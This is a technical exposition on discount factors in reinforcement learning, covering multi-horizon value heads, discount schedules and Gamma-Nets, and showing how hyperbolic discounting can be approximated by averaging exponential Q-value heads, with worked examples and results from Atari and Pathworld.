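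A theoretical case for rising schedules comes from *POMRL*, in which Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) consider an agent that faces a series of related tasks with only $m$ observations of each state-action pair per task. The agent combines the new observations with an average over the earlier tasks. If σ measures how much the tasks differ, the weight on the earlier tasks at task $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2(1+1/t)\,m + 1}$$

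After many tasks with σ = 0.1, this weight is 0.95 for $m$ = 5 and 0.17 for $m$ = 500. The influence of past experience therefore fades as data on the current task accumulates, which a fixed γ does not allow. The model becomes more accurate with each task, so the agent can plan further ahead. Khetarpal and colleagues use this result to derive rules for slowly raising γ and report experiments that support them.

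Raising γ on a schedule also changes the scale of the Q-values during training. For the agent that scores a point every ten decisions, raising γ from 0.97 to 0.997 increases the correct value from 2.8 to 32.8, even if the agent plays no better. While γ is changing, the network's outputs can lag behind the current target because they still partly reflect earlier, lower values of γ.

### What a regularized output measures

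A network trained at γ = 0.9 for regularization still learns the Q-values for γ = 0.9. In the task that gives a reward of 1 at every step, its output of 10 is correct for γ = 0.9 but 90 too low for γ = 0.99. Calling it a shrunken estimate makes sense only if the designer wanted the long-horizon value.

A value estimate learned with a lower discount differs from most shrunken estimates in statistics, where the shrinkage towards zero fades as data accumulates. With a fixed γ the shrinkage is permanent, so even with unlimited data the estimate converges to the short-horizon value. To learn the value at $\gamma_e$, an agent has to raise γ at some point.

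No single constant converts a Q-value learned with a lower discount factor into the value at a higher one, because the ratio between them depends on when the rewards arrive, which cannot be determined from the Q-value alone. A steady stream of rewards is worth ten times as much at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9, but a single reward a hundred steps away is worth about 14,000 times as much.

With little data, the low-γ output can still be the better estimate of the long-horizon value. In the grid tests of Amit and colleagues, lowering γ brought the estimates closer to the true values at γ = 0.99 and improved the ranking of the squares. But rewards outside the goal square were as likely to be negative as positive, so a short horizon left out less accumulated reward than it would in a game where points only add up. In such a game, a low γ may still help the agent choose actions, even though its outputs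 fall far short of the long-horizon values.

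## Networks that estimate several horizons at once

A standard DQN has one discount factor, γ, so all its Q-values estimate return over the same horizon. Some networks instead estimate Q-values for several discount factors from the same experience. The additional estimates contain information about when rewards will arrive, and learning them can change how well the agent plays.

### Shared features and separate heads

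Fedus and colleagues keep the body of the network, which turns the screen image into a list of features, and replace the single output layer with several. Each of these output layers, called value heads, uses the shared features to compute one Q-value per action for its own discount factor $\gamma_i$. With the 256 features of the 2013 DQN, a head for 18 actions adds only 4,626 weights.

One experience can train every head, because the reward and the next state do not depend on γ. In a plain DQN with $N$ heads, head $i$ has its own bootstrapped target, and the loss adds up the errors:

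$$y_i = r + \gamma_i \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a';\theta^-), \qquad L = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(y_i - Q_i(s,a;\theta)\bigr)^2$$

Each error changes the weights of its own head and those of the body, so the features have to serve all the horizons.

The heads can rank actions differently. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 after 10 steps and a reward of 5 after 200, a head with γ = 0.99 gives the higher value to the near reward, while a head with γ = 0.997 gives it to the far one. The designer therefore has to decide how the agent chooses actions. It can follow one head, such as the one with the largest γ, or use a weighted sum of the heads, which is how Fedus and colleagues approximate hyperbolic discounting.

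The target also determines which policy a head evaluates. If each head uses the maximum of its own outputs, as in the formula above, head $i$ estimates the value of the best policy for $\gamma_i$, which the agent may never follow. If every head instead uses the next action that the acting head ranks highest, they all evaluate the same policy, so the differences between heads depend only on when that policy's rewards arrive.

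### Recovering the delay and size of a reward

Suppose a policy leads to one reward of 2 at a delay of 20 steps. The Q-values at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 are

$$2 \times 0.9^{20} \approx 0.243, \qquad 2 \times 0.99^{20} \approx 1.636$$

A value of 1.636 at γ = 0.99 fits many futures, and the head at γ = 0.9 tells them apart:

| Future reward | Q-value at γ = 0.99 | Q-value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.64 immediately | 1.636 | 1.636 |
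| 2 after 20 steps | 1.636 | 0.243 |
| 4.47 after 100 steps | 1.636 | 0.0001 |

The size of the reward cancels when one value is divided by the other, which leaves only the delay $k$:

$$\frac{1.636}{0.243} \approx \left(\frac{0.99}{0.9}\right)^{k} = 1.1^{k}, \qquad k \approx \frac{\ln 6.73}{\ln 1.1} \approx 20$$

Dividing 0.243 by $0.9^{20}$ then gives the size, 2.

Calculating a reward's size and delay from two Q-values with different discount factors assumes that there is only one reward. Two rewards of 1, after 10 and 30 steps, give values of 0.391 at γ = 0.9 and 1.644 at γ = 0.99, from which the calculation wrongly infers a single reward of 1.91 after 15 steps. Adding heads with other discount factors helps distinguish between such cases. For a fixed policy, a Q-value is a power series in γ whose coefficients are the expected rewards at each delay, so the values at every γ would determine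 the expected reward at every step. But they would not distinguish a certain reward of 2 from a 50% chance of 4 and otherwise nothing.

Estimation errors limit what a network can recover. For a reward of 2 after 100 steps, the correct value at γ = 0.9 is only 0.00005. If that head's estimate is 0.01 too high, the formula gives a reward of 1.15 after 45 steps. To locate a distant reward, a network needs at least two heads whose horizons are long enough for the reward to noticeably affect their values.

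In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Paul Masset and co-authors studied learning at several timescales in animals. Many neuroscientists interpret the firing of midbrain dopamine neurons as a reward prediction error, much like the difference between target and estimate in Q-learning. In mice performing two tasks, different neurons encoded this error with different discount factors. A neuron's discount factor in one task correlated with its discount factor in the other, which suggests that it is a property of the cell. The paper also shows that learning at many timescales has computational benefits for artificial agents. For example, it lets them separate the size of a reward from its delay. The recordings support the variety of discount factors but don't show whether other brain areas decode reward times from them.

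### Extra heads as an auxiliary task

An auxiliary task is an extra prediction that a network learns in order to improve its shared features. Fedus and colleagues found that learning Q-values at other discount factors can serve as an auxiliary task, even if the agent never uses those values to choose an action.

Multi-Rainbow builds on Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN. It keeps three of them: learning a distribution of returns instead of an average, adding up three observed rewards before bootstrapping, and prioritized replay, which picks experiences with large errors more often. It adds ten value heads with different values of γ and acts only on the head with the largest, 0.99. On 19 games, acting on a hyperbolic mixture of the heads instead made no significant difference, so learning the extra values seems to account for the improvement over Rainbow.

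The full comparison covered 60 Atari games with three runs of each. Multi-Rainbow scored higher than Rainbow on 39 games, lower on 18 and the same on three. Many of the differences are too small to mean much with so few runs. In 22 games the score changed by less than 5%. Of the 35 larger changes, 23 were gains and 12 were losses, and some were dramatic:

| Game | Rainbow | Multi-Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
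| Seaquest | 11,792 | 64,985 |
| Phoenix | 8,979 | 23,720 |
| Space Invaders | 4,928 | 8,802 |
| Pooyan | 6,348 | 4,670 |
| James Bond | 1,264 | 773 |
| Private Eye | 21,591 | 889 |

The gain on Seaquest looks smaller compared with C51, which learns a distribution of returns, as Rainbow does, but lacks Rainbow's other additions. C51 scored 38,243 on this game without extra heads, so part of the gain only made up for a weakness of Rainbow.

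Adding the heads to C51 raised scores more consistently, with gains in nine of ten randomly chosen games. Fedus and colleagues then added Rainbow's other components to this Multi-C51 agent one at a time. Targets with several observed rewards worked well with the extra heads, but prioritized replay lowered scores on Pong, Venture, Gravitar and Zaxxon. Earlier work had found prioritized replay helpful on Pong, Gravitar and Zaxxon, but had not included it in the comparison for Venture.

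The priority of each experience was its error averaged over all ten heads, so the head that chose the actions had a tenth of the weight. An experience that mattered for acting could therefore get a low priority. Fedus and colleagues tried using the error of the largest-γ head alone. Early results favoured this, but the runs were only about half finished.

In 2022, Ali, Nafi and colleagues tested the idea in *Efficient Multi-Horizon Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* with a deeper network and a different selection of Rainbow's components. Their five heads had discount factors of about 0.906, 0.951, 0.972, 0.984 and 0.99, which correspond to horizons of 11, 21, 36, 61 and 100 steps. With the settings that Fedus and colleagues list, the same spacing rule gives Multi-Rainbow's ten heads discount factors between about 0.969 and 0.99. Its shortest auxiliary horizon would then be about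 a third of the acting horizon.

Ali and colleagues ran most of their tests on Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps and then played levels they had not seen. Over five runs per game, agents with several horizons matched or beat a single-horizon agent on every game except Heist and StarPilot. In a first test on four games, choosing actions with the head that had the smallest γ gave poor results, and Ali and colleagues dropped that option from later runs. On eight Atari games, several horizons beat one in most cases, in line with the earlier findings.

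These comparisons show that the extra heads often help, but not why. The usual explanation is that they improve the shared features. However, the heads also add losses, which changes the size of the updates to the body, and neither paper separates this effect from the effect of what the heads predict.

### A long horizon as a sum of differences

The heads in Multi-Rainbow learn side by side, and each bootstraps from its own estimates. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, use the short-horizon values as building blocks for the long-horizon one. For a fixed policy and an increasing series of discount factors $\gamma_0, \gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_Z$, let $V_z$ be the value of a state at $\gamma_z$. The first component is $W_0 = V_0$, and each later one is the difference

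$$W_z = V_z - V_{z-1}$$

Adding the components up to $z$ gives back $V_z$, because the intermediate values cancel.

Each difference has a Bellman equation of its own. Writing out both values one step ahead, the immediate reward appears in each and cancels:

$$W_z(s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma_z V_z(s') - \gamma_{z-1}V_{z-1}(s')\bigr]$$

Replacing $V_z(s')$ by $V_{z-1}(s') + W_z(s')$ and collecting terms gives

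$$W_z(s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\gamma_z-\gamma_{z-1})\,V_{z-1}(s') + \gamma_z W_z(s')\bigr]$$

This has the form of an ordinary value equation with discount $\gamma_z$, except that $(\gamma_z-\gamma_{z-1})V_{z-1}(s')$ replaces the reward. The component for each horizon therefore learns from the value at the next shorter horizon.

For the reward of 2 after 20 steps, the difference between the values at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9 is 1.393. One step later, the value at γ = 0.9 is 0.270 and the difference is 1.382. The equation gives 0.09 × 0.270 + 0.99 × 1.382, which is again 1.393.

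The difference between the values at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9 weights a reward at delay $k$ by $0.99^k - 0.9^k$, which is zero for an immediate reward, peaks at 0.71 after about 25 steps and falls to 0.37 after 100. It mostly covers rewards beyond the near future, which the value at γ = 0.9 accounts for.

The decomposition does not automatically improve learning. Romoff and colleagues prove that, for estimates that are linear in fixed features, it makes the same updates as ordinary TD learning if all the components have the same step size, the same number of observed rewards in their targets and matching starting weights. Any benefit must therefore come from treating the components differently. Their default rule roughly doubles the effective horizon from one component to the next and gives each a target with about $1/(1-\gamma_z)$ observed rewards. The short-horizon components then have less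 noisy targets, which reduces the paper's error bound, but the bound also gains a term because errors in the short-horizon estimates pass into the longer ones.

In a ring of five states, this rule matched or beat a single estimate for every horizon they tried, from 4 to 250 steps. They then added it to PPO, the policy-learning algorithm from the earlier time-limit experiments, and trained it on nine hard Atari games with fairly frequent rewards. A control agent had the same extra outputs but added them together and trained the sum as one value. The table gives average scores over ten runs for the version that performed better on the two games where the method did worst.

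| Game | Rewards per 100 steps | PPO | PPO with extra outputs | PPO with value differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 13.5 | 21,038 | 23,511 | 29,014 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 13.3 | 1,888 | 1,876 | 2,241 |
| Q*bert | 12.3 | 11,735 | 10,594 | 13,092 |
| Zaxxon | 1.2 | 7,366 | 7,006 | 3,291 |
| Wizard of Wor | 1.1 | 3,408 | 2,870 | 2,440 |

Results on the other four games were less clear. The method helped where rewards were frequent and hurt where they were scarce. When rewards are scarce, the components with short horizons have little to learn from, and their errors carry over to the components with longer horizons. Romoff and colleagues matched the baseline on Zaxxon and Wizard of Wor by using only two components and raising the shorter horizon to 3 or 12 steps.

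The components can also help a designer interpret the agent's predictions, since a single value would show only their total. In one game that Romoff and colleagues plot, the longest-horizon component starts to decline well before the agent loses a life, while the short-horizon ones continue to follow nearby events.

In Q-learning, the heads must share the same next action, because the derivation assumes that both values follow the same policy. If each head takes its own maximum, the greedy actions can differ and the terms no longer combine. *Composite Q-learning* (2019) applies the decomposition to Q-values inside TD3, where a separate policy network supplies the next action for all the components. It uses one-step targets because multi-step targets are hard to apply to data from another policy.

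### The discount factor as an input

A network with heads at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 has no output for γ = 0.95. *Gamma-Nets* (Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues, 2019) makes γ an input alongside the state, so one network can estimate the value at any γ in the range it has trained on. Every transition can be used to compute a target for any γ, and the algorithm trains on several values of γ in each update.

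How the algorithm draws γ determines which horizons it trains on most. If it draws γ evenly between 0 and 1, nine out of ten draws have a horizon of less than 10 steps. If it draws the horizon evenly between 1 and 100 steps, only about one in eleven does. Sherstan and colleagues recommend drawing some values each way. They also recommend giving the network both γ and the horizon 1/(1 − γ) as inputs, because long horizons are close together on the γ scale and short ones are close together on the horizon scale.

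Because values grow with the horizon, errors at long horizons can dominate the shared weights. The remedy starts from the rescaled value $f = (1-\gamma)V$, whose one-step error is

$$(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma f(s') - f(s) = (1-\gamma)\bigl(r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\bigr)$$

The network can therefore still output the ordinary value $V$, and the algorithm only has to multiply each error by 1 − γ. This improved accuracy on the Atari game Centipede. On other games it generally improved accuracy at short horizons and reduced it at medium and long ones.

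To measure accuracy, Sherstan and colleagues trained a Rainbow agent on Centipede, froze its policy and trained a separate network to predict the value of that policy. They restored the game at 269 different points in play, ran 1,000 episodes from each and compared the average discounted return with the prediction. The network that took γ as an input was slightly less accurate than separate networks that each learned one fixed γ. It was also less accurate than interpolating between the outputs of the fixed networks for the two nearest horizons.

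Interpolation works only if the horizons are close together. For the reward of 2 after 20 steps, the correct value at γ = 0.95 is 0.717. Interpolating between the values at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 gives 1.017 on the γ scale and 0.398 on the horizon scale. Sherstan and colleagues used more closely spaced horizons, and the two scales gave similar results.

Some networks in these tests had a low average error even though they had learned to output the average return in every state. Sherstan and colleagues therefore also checked whether predictions rose and fell with the true returns.

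In a smaller test, a person steered a robot arm around a wire maze for about 12 minutes while the method predicted the speed of the arm's shoulder joint. The network with γ as an input had a lower total error than separate predictors at horizons of 10, 30 and 60 steps, and a slightly higher error at 100 steps. All these experiments evaluated a fixed policy, so they do not show whether an agent could learn to act well from such a network.

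### Choosing among discounts while learning

Agent57, a 2020 Atari agent, learns 32 policies. Each policy has its own discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999, and its own weight for a bonus that rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. The network takes the policy's index as an input. Policies that explore more have lower discount factors, and the policy with no exploration bonus has the highest, 0.9999, which gives it an effective horizon of 10,000 decisions.

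A controller chooses which of the 32 policies to run in each episode, favouring those with high recent scores but also trying those it has not used much lately. It compares undiscounted scores, so it can pick whichever γ brings the most points in a given game at a given stage of training. Each policy's Q-values still estimate its own discounted return. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. Exploration bonuses, a network with memory and a very large amount of training also contributed, so the result does not show how much having many discounts helped.

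In 2018 Zhongwen Xu, Hado van Hasselt and David Silver adjusted γ by gradient descent, using a method called a meta-gradient. The algorithm updates the network with the current γ, then tests the updated network on further experience. The test uses a separate objective with a fixed discount, so that different settings of γ are compared by the same standard. The algorithm then calculates how a slightly different γ would have changed the result and moves γ in the better direction.

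The value estimates can lag behind a changing γ, as they can with a fixed schedule. Sherstan and colleagues describe how Xu and co-authors gave γ to both the value and policy networks as an input, encoded as a learned list of 16 numbers. The networks can then adjust their outputs when γ changes, instead of relearning everything.

In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) learn a separate discount for each state. A small network outputs γ(s), between 0.9 and 0.999, and the target becomes $r + \gamma(s)V(s')$. They reason that the agent should bootstrap less in states where value estimates are less reliable.

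Training γ(s) to minimize the squared difference between the target and the current estimate can fail because γ(s) is part of the target. Suppose the reward is 0, the estimate for the current state is 4.6 and the estimate for the next state is 5. Setting γ(s) to 0.92 makes the target 4.6 and the error zero, whether or not 4.6 is correct. On a simulated navigation task, this objective produced nearly the same discount in every state, with a mean of 0.911 and a standard deviation of 0.0014.

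AdaGamma instead compares the one-step target with a separate estimate $G$, which adds up five observed rewards before bootstrapping and uses a constant reference discount $\bar\gamma$:

$$\bigl(r + \gamma(s)V(s') - G\bigr)^2$$

The algorithm treats $V$ and $G$ as fixed when it adjusts γ(s), so it cannot reduce the error by changing $G$. If $G$ were 4.8 in the example, the best γ(s) would be 0.96. With this objective, the discount on the navigation task had a mean of 0.971 and a standard deviation of 0.022. Average returns differed modestly, at 27.2 and 26.4.

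If the value estimates were already exact for the reference discount, $G$ would on average equal $r + \bar\gamma V(s')$, and the best fit would be $\bar\gamma$ in every state. This holds for the plain objective, without the penalties and the bonus for random behaviour that the full algorithm can include. The learned discounts therefore differ from the reference where the estimates disagree with the observed rewards. They mostly reflect how accurate the value network is, rather than how much the designer cares about later rewards.

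The main tests used SAC, an algorithm that trains Q-networks and a policy network together and rewards some randomness in the agent's actions. Over five runs on a simulated humanoid, the average score rose from 5,371 with a fixed γ of 0.99 to 6,908 with AdaGamma. On a four-legged robot it rose from 3,101 to 4,130, but the standard deviations were 748 and 1,155. Wang and colleagues also tried a fixed γ equal to the average of the learned discounts. This did worse than AdaGamma, so the gain did not come only from a better average horizon.

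They also bound how far a change in the discount can move the Q-values of a fixed policy. Without the bonus for randomness, and with rewards no larger than $R$ in size,

$$\max_{s,a}\left|Q_{\gamma_1}(s,a) - Q_{\gamma_2}(s,a)\right| \le \frac{R\,\max_s|\gamma_1(s)-\gamma_2(s)|}{(1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)}$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are upper limits on the two discounts. For a constant reward of 1 per step, the bound is exact. Raising γ from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the value from 50 to 100, and the formula gives 0.01/(0.02 × 0.01) = 50 for the difference. For discounts that vary over AdaGamma's full range, the bound says little. Compared with a constant γ of 0.98, it allows a difference of 4,000$R$, although no value in that range can exceed 1,000$R$.

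A state-dependent discount also makes an individual output harder to interpret. The weight of a future reward is the product of the discounts along the way, as with White's transition-dependent discounts. Two equal outputs can therefore include rewards over very different stretches of time, depending on which states the agent expects to pass through.

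## Hyperbolic discounting built from exponential value heads

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward at delay $t$ the weight 1/(1 + kt), which drops quickly at first and slowly later. A larger constant $k$ makes the weight fall faster. With k = 0.05, it is 0.5 after 20 steps, 0.17 after 100 and 0.02 after 1,000. An exponential discount that also reaches 0.5 after 20 steps (γ ≈ 0.966) falls to 0.03 after 100 steps and practically zero after 1,000. According to the behavioural research that Fedus and colleagues cite, humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons all discount in a roughly hyperbolic way.

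A weighted average of exponential discount curves with many different values of γ produces the hyperbolic curve, which no single γ can match. A network with several value heads, each with its own γ, can therefore approximate a hyperbolically discounted Q-value by taking a weighted average of the heads' outputs. Fedus and colleagues originally used the heads for this purpose.

### Preference reversal

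Fedus and colleagues imagine a stranger who offers either $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money now. If the choice is between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366 days, many of the same people would wait the extra day. This switch is a preference reversal, and hyperbolic discounting reproduces it. With k = 1 and one step per day, a reward of 1 now is worth 1 and a reward of 1.1 a step later is worth 1.1/2 = 0.55. A year later the two values are

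$$\frac{1}{1+365} \approx 0.00273 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1.1}{1+366} \approx 0.00300$$

so the larger reward wins. The order changes when the smaller reward is nine steps away, where both are worth exactly 0.1. One more step of waiting halves the weight of an immediate reward, but it multiplies the weight of a reward nine steps away by 10/11.

With exponential discounting, an extra step always multiplies the weight by γ. The larger reward is then the better choice whenever 1.1γ is above 1, which means γ above 0.909, whether the offer concerns tomorrow or next year. Fedus and colleagues credit Robert Strotz (1955) with showing that no other discount function of the delay alone has this property. For two rewards $s$ steps apart, the preference stays the same at every distance only if $d(t+s)/d(t)$ does not depend on $t$. At $t = 0$ this ratio is $d(s)$, so

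$$d(t+s) = d(t)\,d(s)$$

and over whole steps this gives $d(t) = d(1)^t$, which is exponential discounting with γ = d(1).

A preference reversal makes an agent that replans abandon its earlier plan. At step 0 the agent prefers the reward of 1.1 at step 366 and plans to wait for it. If it measures every delay from the present, then at step 357 the two rewards are eight and nine steps away and worth 0.111 and 0.110, so it switches to the earlier one. By then it may have given up something to keep the later reward available. An agent is time-inconsistent if a plan that was optimal at the start stops being optimal later, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

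Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter (2011) studied a broader class of discount functions, which can also depend on the agent's age. According to the summary of the later version of this work in *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026), a policy stays consistent if and only if the relative weights of future rewards stay the same throughout the agent's life. Hyperbolic weights can meet this condition if the agent always measures delays from the start of the episode. At step 365 it still compares 1/366 with 1.1/367 and takes the larger reward as planned. This agent has to know what step it is on, because the same situation can call for different actions early and late in an episode.

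### Discounting under an unknown risk

Peter Sozou (1998) gave hyperbolic discounting a rational basis. Ordinary discounting corresponds to a known constant hazard rate λ, with a chance $e^{-\lambda t} = \gamma^t$ of surviving to time $t$. Suppose instead that the agent knows the risk is constant but not how large it is, and that its belief about λ follows an exponential distribution with mean $k$:

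$$p(\lambda) = \frac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}$$

Its expected chance of surviving to time $t$ is the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over this belief:

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{1/k+t} = \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

Other beliefs about λ give other discount curves. If λ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum $m$, the expected probability of surviving to time $t$ is $(1-e^{-mt})/(mt)$.

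The hyperbolic curve flattens because survival is evidence about the risk. An agent that has lasted a long time has probably drawn a low hazard rate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022), Bayes' rule gives the updated belief, which for the exponential case has mean

$$\frac{k}{1+kt}$$

With k = 0.05, the expected hazard rate is 0.05 at the start, 0.025 after surviving 20 steps and 0.008 after 100.

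An agent that updates its belief this way is time-consistent. At step 365 in the earlier example, with k = 1, its chance of surviving one more step is 366/367, so waiting for 1.1 is better than taking 1. Sozou's argument therefore supports counting time from the start of the episode. An agent that restarts the curve 1/(1 + kt) at every step behaves as if it had learned nothing from surviving so far.

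Fedus and colleagues apply the argument to Q-values. At the start of each episode, the environment samples a hazard rate from the exponential distribution, which the agent does not observe. For a fixed policy, the expected undiscounted return in this risky environment equals the hyperbolically discounted return in the same environment without the risk. A designer who expects unknown dangers after training can therefore train the agent in a safe simulator with hyperbolic discounting.

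### An average over discount factors

Q-learning cannot estimate hyperbolic values in the usual way, because the bootstrapped target multiplies the whole value of the next state by one number, γ. With k = 1, the hyperbolic weights of the next three rewards are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. In the value of the next state, the second and third rewards have weights 1 and 1/2, so the second must be multiplied by 1/2 and the third by 2/3 to get the correct weights.

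Fedus and colleagues avoid the problem by writing the hyperbolic curve as an average of exponential ones. Substituting $\gamma = e^{-\lambda}$ into Sozou's integral gives

$$\frac{1}{1+kt} = \int_0^1 w(\gamma)\,\gamma^t\,d\gamma, \qquad w(\gamma) = \frac{1}{k}\gamma^{1/k-1}$$

Since a Q-value is a sum of rewards with these weights, the same average applies to Q-values. For a fixed policy π with finite returns,

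$$Q^{\pi}_{\text{hyp}}(s,a) = \int_0^1 w(\gamma)\,Q^{\pi}_{\gamma}(s,a)\,d\gamma$$

Each $Q^{\pi}_{\gamma}$ satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation, so a value head can learn it. In 2009, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and David Redish modelled hyperbolic choice similarly, using many simple learners, each with a different γ. Their model chose among the learners at random, whereas Fedus and colleagues average the heads' outputs.

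A network has a finite number of heads, so a Riemann sum, which adds up the areas of rectangles under a curve, replaces the integral:

$$Q_{\text{hyp}}(s,a) \approx \sum_i (\gamma_{i+1}-\gamma_i)\,w(\gamma_i)\,Q_{\gamma_i}(s,a)$$

The weight is concentrated near γ = 1. With k = 0.05, 88% of it lies above γ = 0.9 and 18% above 0.99. Fedus and colleagues found that this sharp peak made their first approximations less accurate. The substitution $g = \gamma^{1/k}$ spreads the weight evenly, because

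$$\int_0^1 g^{kt}\,dg = \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

The head for $g_i$ has discount factor $g_i^k$, and its weight is the gap between $g_i$ and $g_{i+1}$. The points $g_i = 1-b^i$ get closer together near 1, and the constant $b$ is chosen so that the highest discount factor equals a cap $\gamma_{\max}$.

The cap is necessary because learning becomes unstable as γ approaches 1, but it removes the patient end of the average. Integrating only up to $\gamma_{\max}$ gives

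$$\int_0^{\gamma_{\max}} w(\gamma)\,\gamma^t\,d\gamma = \frac{\gamma_{\max}^{\,t+1/k}}{1+kt}$$

The appendix of the 2019 paper gives $\gamma_{\max}$ the exponent $kt$, which does not follow from the paper's integral. With either exponent, the error grows with the delay. The table shows the weights for k = 0.05. Its last column is a Riemann sum of ten rectangles. Their spacing follows the code that Fedus and colleagues released, as described by Moghimi and colleagues.

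| Delay | Hyperbolic weight | Integral up to γ = 0.99 | Integral up to γ = 0.999 | Ten rectangles up to γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.818 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.334 | 0.480 | 0.384 |
| 100 | 0.167 | 0.050 | 0.148 | 0.119 |

The sum is always too low because each rectangle takes its height from the lower end of its interval. The later weights shrink by a larger factor, so the approximation discounts later rewards more steeply than the hyperbolic curve does. This can change the choice of action, whereas shrinking all the weights by the same factor would not. Fedus and colleagues chose the lower-endpoint rule for simplicity and note that better ones exist.

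### Pathworld

Pathworld is a small task that Fedus and colleagues designed to test the approximation. The agent makes one decision, which path to follow. Path $i$ is $i^2$ steps long and ends in a reward of $i$, so longer paths give larger rewards but carry more risk. There is no risk during training. In the test, each episode has a hidden hazard rate drawn from an exponential distribution with mean k = 0.05, and the agent is scored on its expected undiscounted reward.

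The true value of path $i$ is therefore $i/(1+0.05i^2)$. The table compares it with the Q-values at two fixed discounts.

| Path | Length | True value | Q-value at γ = 0.975 | Q-value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.67 | 1.81 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.22 | 2.67 | 3.41 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.22 | 2.66 | 3.89 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.03 | 2.02 | 4.28 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.67 | 0.80 | 3.66 |

Paths 4 and 5 are equally good. An agent with γ = 0.975 correctly chooses path 4, but its estimates are too high for the middle paths and too low for the long ones. If paths 4 and 5 were closed, whether it chose correctly between paths 3 and 6 would depend on these errors. It would also estimate very different values for paths 2 and 10, which are equally good. With γ = 0.99, the agent chooses path 7 and expects more than twice what it will get on average.

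Fedus and colleagues measured the mean squared error of the estimates over all paths. They also tested what happens when the agent's assumptions about risk are wrong.

| Hazard rate in the test | Discounting in training | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Exponential, mean 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 0.493 |
| Exponential, mean 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.025 | 0.814 |
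| Exponential, mean 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 1.281 |
| Exponential, mean 0.05 | Several fixed values of γ | 0.566 to 2.809 |
| Uniform, mean 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.235 |
| Uniform, mean 0.05 | γ = 0.975 | 0.266 |
| Uniform, mean 0.05 | γ = 0.95 | 0.470 |
| Uniform, mean 0.05 | γ = 0.99 | 4.029 |

The near-perfect result in the first row depends on the agent having the right family of hazard distributions and the right $k$. Fedus and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic discounting is still generally more reliable than a fixed discount when $k$ is off by a factor of two. This holds against most fixed discounts, but the best of them had a lower error than the hyperbolic agent with k = 0.025. Under a uniform hazard, the hyperbolic agent's lead over γ = 0.975 almost disappears. Choosing that γ requires some knowledge of the risk, but so does choosing a good $k$.

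The error also depends on the cap. With the correct $k$, it was 0.002 for a cap of 0.999, 0.233 for 0.99 and 1.638 for 0.95, so a hyperbolic agent with a low cap can do worse than a well-chosen single γ.

The agent decides only once in Pathworld, so it cannot later reverse its choice. There is only one way to continue after choosing a path, so every head evaluates the same future. The task therefore tests how well a sum of heads approximates the hyperbolic curve, but not what the sum means when the agent has more decisions to make.

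### What the average measures when the agent keeps choosing

The identity between the hyperbolic Q-value and the average of exponential ones holds for one fixed policy. If each head's target uses the maximum of its own outputs, the head for γ estimates $Q^*_\gamma$ instead, and different heads can assume different behaviour after the same action. Since $Q^*_\gamma$ is at least as large as the Q-value of any other policy at γ,

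$$\int_0^1 w(\gamma)\,Q^*_{\gamma}(s,a)\,d\gamma \;\ge\; \max_{\pi}\int_0^1 w(\gamma)\,Q^{\pi}_{\gamma}(s,a)\,d\gamma$$

The right-hand side is the best hyperbolically discounted return that any single policy can achieve after action $a$. The left-hand side is the expected undiscounted return of an agent that takes action $a$, learns the hazard rate immediately afterwards, and then acts optimally for that rate, which the real agent never learns.

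The earlier choice between a reward of 1 after 10 steps and a reward of 5 after 200 shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that the agent can either collect 0.8 now, which ends the episode, or move to a fork where it chooses between these two rewards, with both delays counted from now. With k = 0.05, the near reward is worth 1/1.5 = 0.667 and the far one 5/11 = 0.455, so moving to the fork is worth at most 0.667 and the agent should take the 0.8. But heads with γ below about 0.9916 assume that the agent will take the near reward, and heads above it assume the far one. The average of their values is

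$$\int_0^{0.9916} 20\gamma^{19}\gamma^{10}\,d\gamma + \int_{0.9916}^{1} 20\gamma^{19}\cdot 5\gamma^{200}\,d\gamma \approx 0.517 + 0.384 = 0.90$$

The agent therefore gives up 0.8 and moves to the fork, where it takes the near reward. More heads or a higher cap would not correct this error, because the calculation already uses the exact integral.

Fedus and colleagues derive their identity for a fixed policy but say they learn the heads with standard Q-learning. They do not specify which next action each head uses. In standard Q-learning, each head would use the action that maximizes its own value, and the average would then overestimate the hyperbolic value wherever the heads disagree about what to do next. If all the heads have the same best policy, the average equals the hyperbolic value apart from the approximation errors.

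Moghimi and colleagues remove the ambiguity in their algorithm. They find the next action with the highest combined value and use it in the target of every head. All the heads therefore evaluate the policy that the agent follows, and their average is the hyperbolically discounted return of that policy. In the example, every head's target would use the near reward, so the fork would be worth 0.667 and the agent would take the 0.8.

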